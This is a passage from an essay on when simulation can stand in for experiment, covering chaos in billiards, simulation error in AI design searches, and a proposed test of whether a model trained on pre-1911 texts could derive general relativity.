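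Often there's a shortcut. The pressure of a gas is an average over an enormous number of molecules, so their individual peculiarities cancel out. For $N$ molecules, the typical relative fluctuation is around

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

which is one part in 100 billion for $10^{22}$ molecules, roughly the number in half a litre of air. Nobody has to follow a single molecule to calculate the pressure. But anyone who wants to know which molecule will hit a particular spot on the glass has to follow them all, and will soon lose track.

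Billiard balls show how quickly this can happen. Suppose each collision makes an error in the angle ten times larger. An initial error $e_0$ then grows after $n$ collisions to

$$e_n = 10^n\,e_0$$

If the first shot in billiards is off by a millionth of a radian, a prediction of where the balls will go is useless after about six collisions. As with the weather, more precise measurement extends the forecast only slightly, and even perfect measurement wouldn't help for long. The essay cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that the gravity of people standing near the table makes even ideal balls unpredictable after six or seven collisions.

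Engineers, however, mostly avoid building things that behave like this. They choose designs for wings and bridges that respond only slightly to a small change in load, much as Bostrom's designer picks parts that will work despite incomplete knowledge. Simulation is therefore more useful for inventing machines than for predicting the world in general.

The human body is harder to predict, because a drug's effect depends on many processes that influence one another over months or years. The essay argues that doctors often have to give people the drug and wait. That's true today, but a shortcut may still exist. As Amodei notes, decades of careful physics modelling made limited progress on predicting the shapes of proteins. The program AlphaFold then learned to predict them well from structures that people had already measured. The essay concedes that there is no general way to tell in advance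 which problems have a shortcut.

A decent simulation can still mislead an AI that relies on it too heavily. Suppose the true quality of possible designs varies with a spread of $\tau$, and the simulation's errors have a spread of $\sigma$. If both follow a bell curve, a design that the simulation rates $x$ above average is really better than average by only

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,x$$

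on average. When the errors are as large as the real differences, half of the predicted advantage disappears. When they are twice as large, four-fifths of it does. An AI that searches through a billion designs will find some with spectacular scores, but many of them will owe those scores to the simulation's mistakes. Claude's protein scores were clearly useful for predicting which designs would bind, but they said little about how tightly. A few physical trials can reveal this sort of error, and the AI can then correct the simulation before searching again.

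### General relativity from a library

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a test of what a machine could discover from existing records alone. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

The date suits the purpose because the main ingredients were already in print. Unlike Archimedes, a physicist in 1911 could have read about special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces, and Einstein's observation that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. There was also an unexplained measurement. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and the rotation was faster than Newton's theory could explain by about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity predicts an extra rotation on each orbit of

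$$\frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a\,(1-e^2)}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the mass of the Sun, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ the average of Mercury's greatest and least distances from the Sun, and $e$ a measure of how stretched the orbit is. This comes to about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury goes around about 415 times a century, so the total is 43. The model could therefore check its theory against a known fact without anyone doing a new experiment, which makes this a much fairer test than Yudkowsky's video of a falling apple.

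Success would be strong evidence that an AI can find a deep theory in old data, and that existing records may contain other discoveries that everyone has missed. It wouldn't show that the AI could outdo humanity, since one man did the same thing in about four years with some help from mathematicians. It would also be little evidence that an AI could work out facts that weren't in the records. In 1911 the physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered that mercury loses all its electrical resistance when it is cold enough. Physicists had to cool lead and copper to learn that lead does the same at about seven degrees above absolute zero and that copper apparently never does, because they couldn't have worked this out from anything in print at the time.

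Failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models learn from, so the model might fail because it is worse at reasoning than today's models. Researchers have already trained some language models only on old texts, but these are much smaller than the leading models, so it wouldn't show much if they couldn't reinvent Einstein's theory. A failure would mean more if the same model could solve other problems that physicists of the time found difficult.

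The researchers would also have to avoid giving the answer away. It could appear in a wrongly dated book or a later editor's footnote, or in the question itself, if the question mentions that space might be curved. If the model produced thousands of theories and a modern physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would have done an important part of the work. The model should have to choose its own best theory, as in Luuk's proposed test with ranked lists.

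General relativity is also only one discovery, and an unusually theoretical one. The broader test of counting how many later discoveries a model proposes would be more informative, especially if it included drugs, alloys and manufacturing methods. It would give a first estimate of how much know-how people gained by trial and error that they could have worked out by reasoning.
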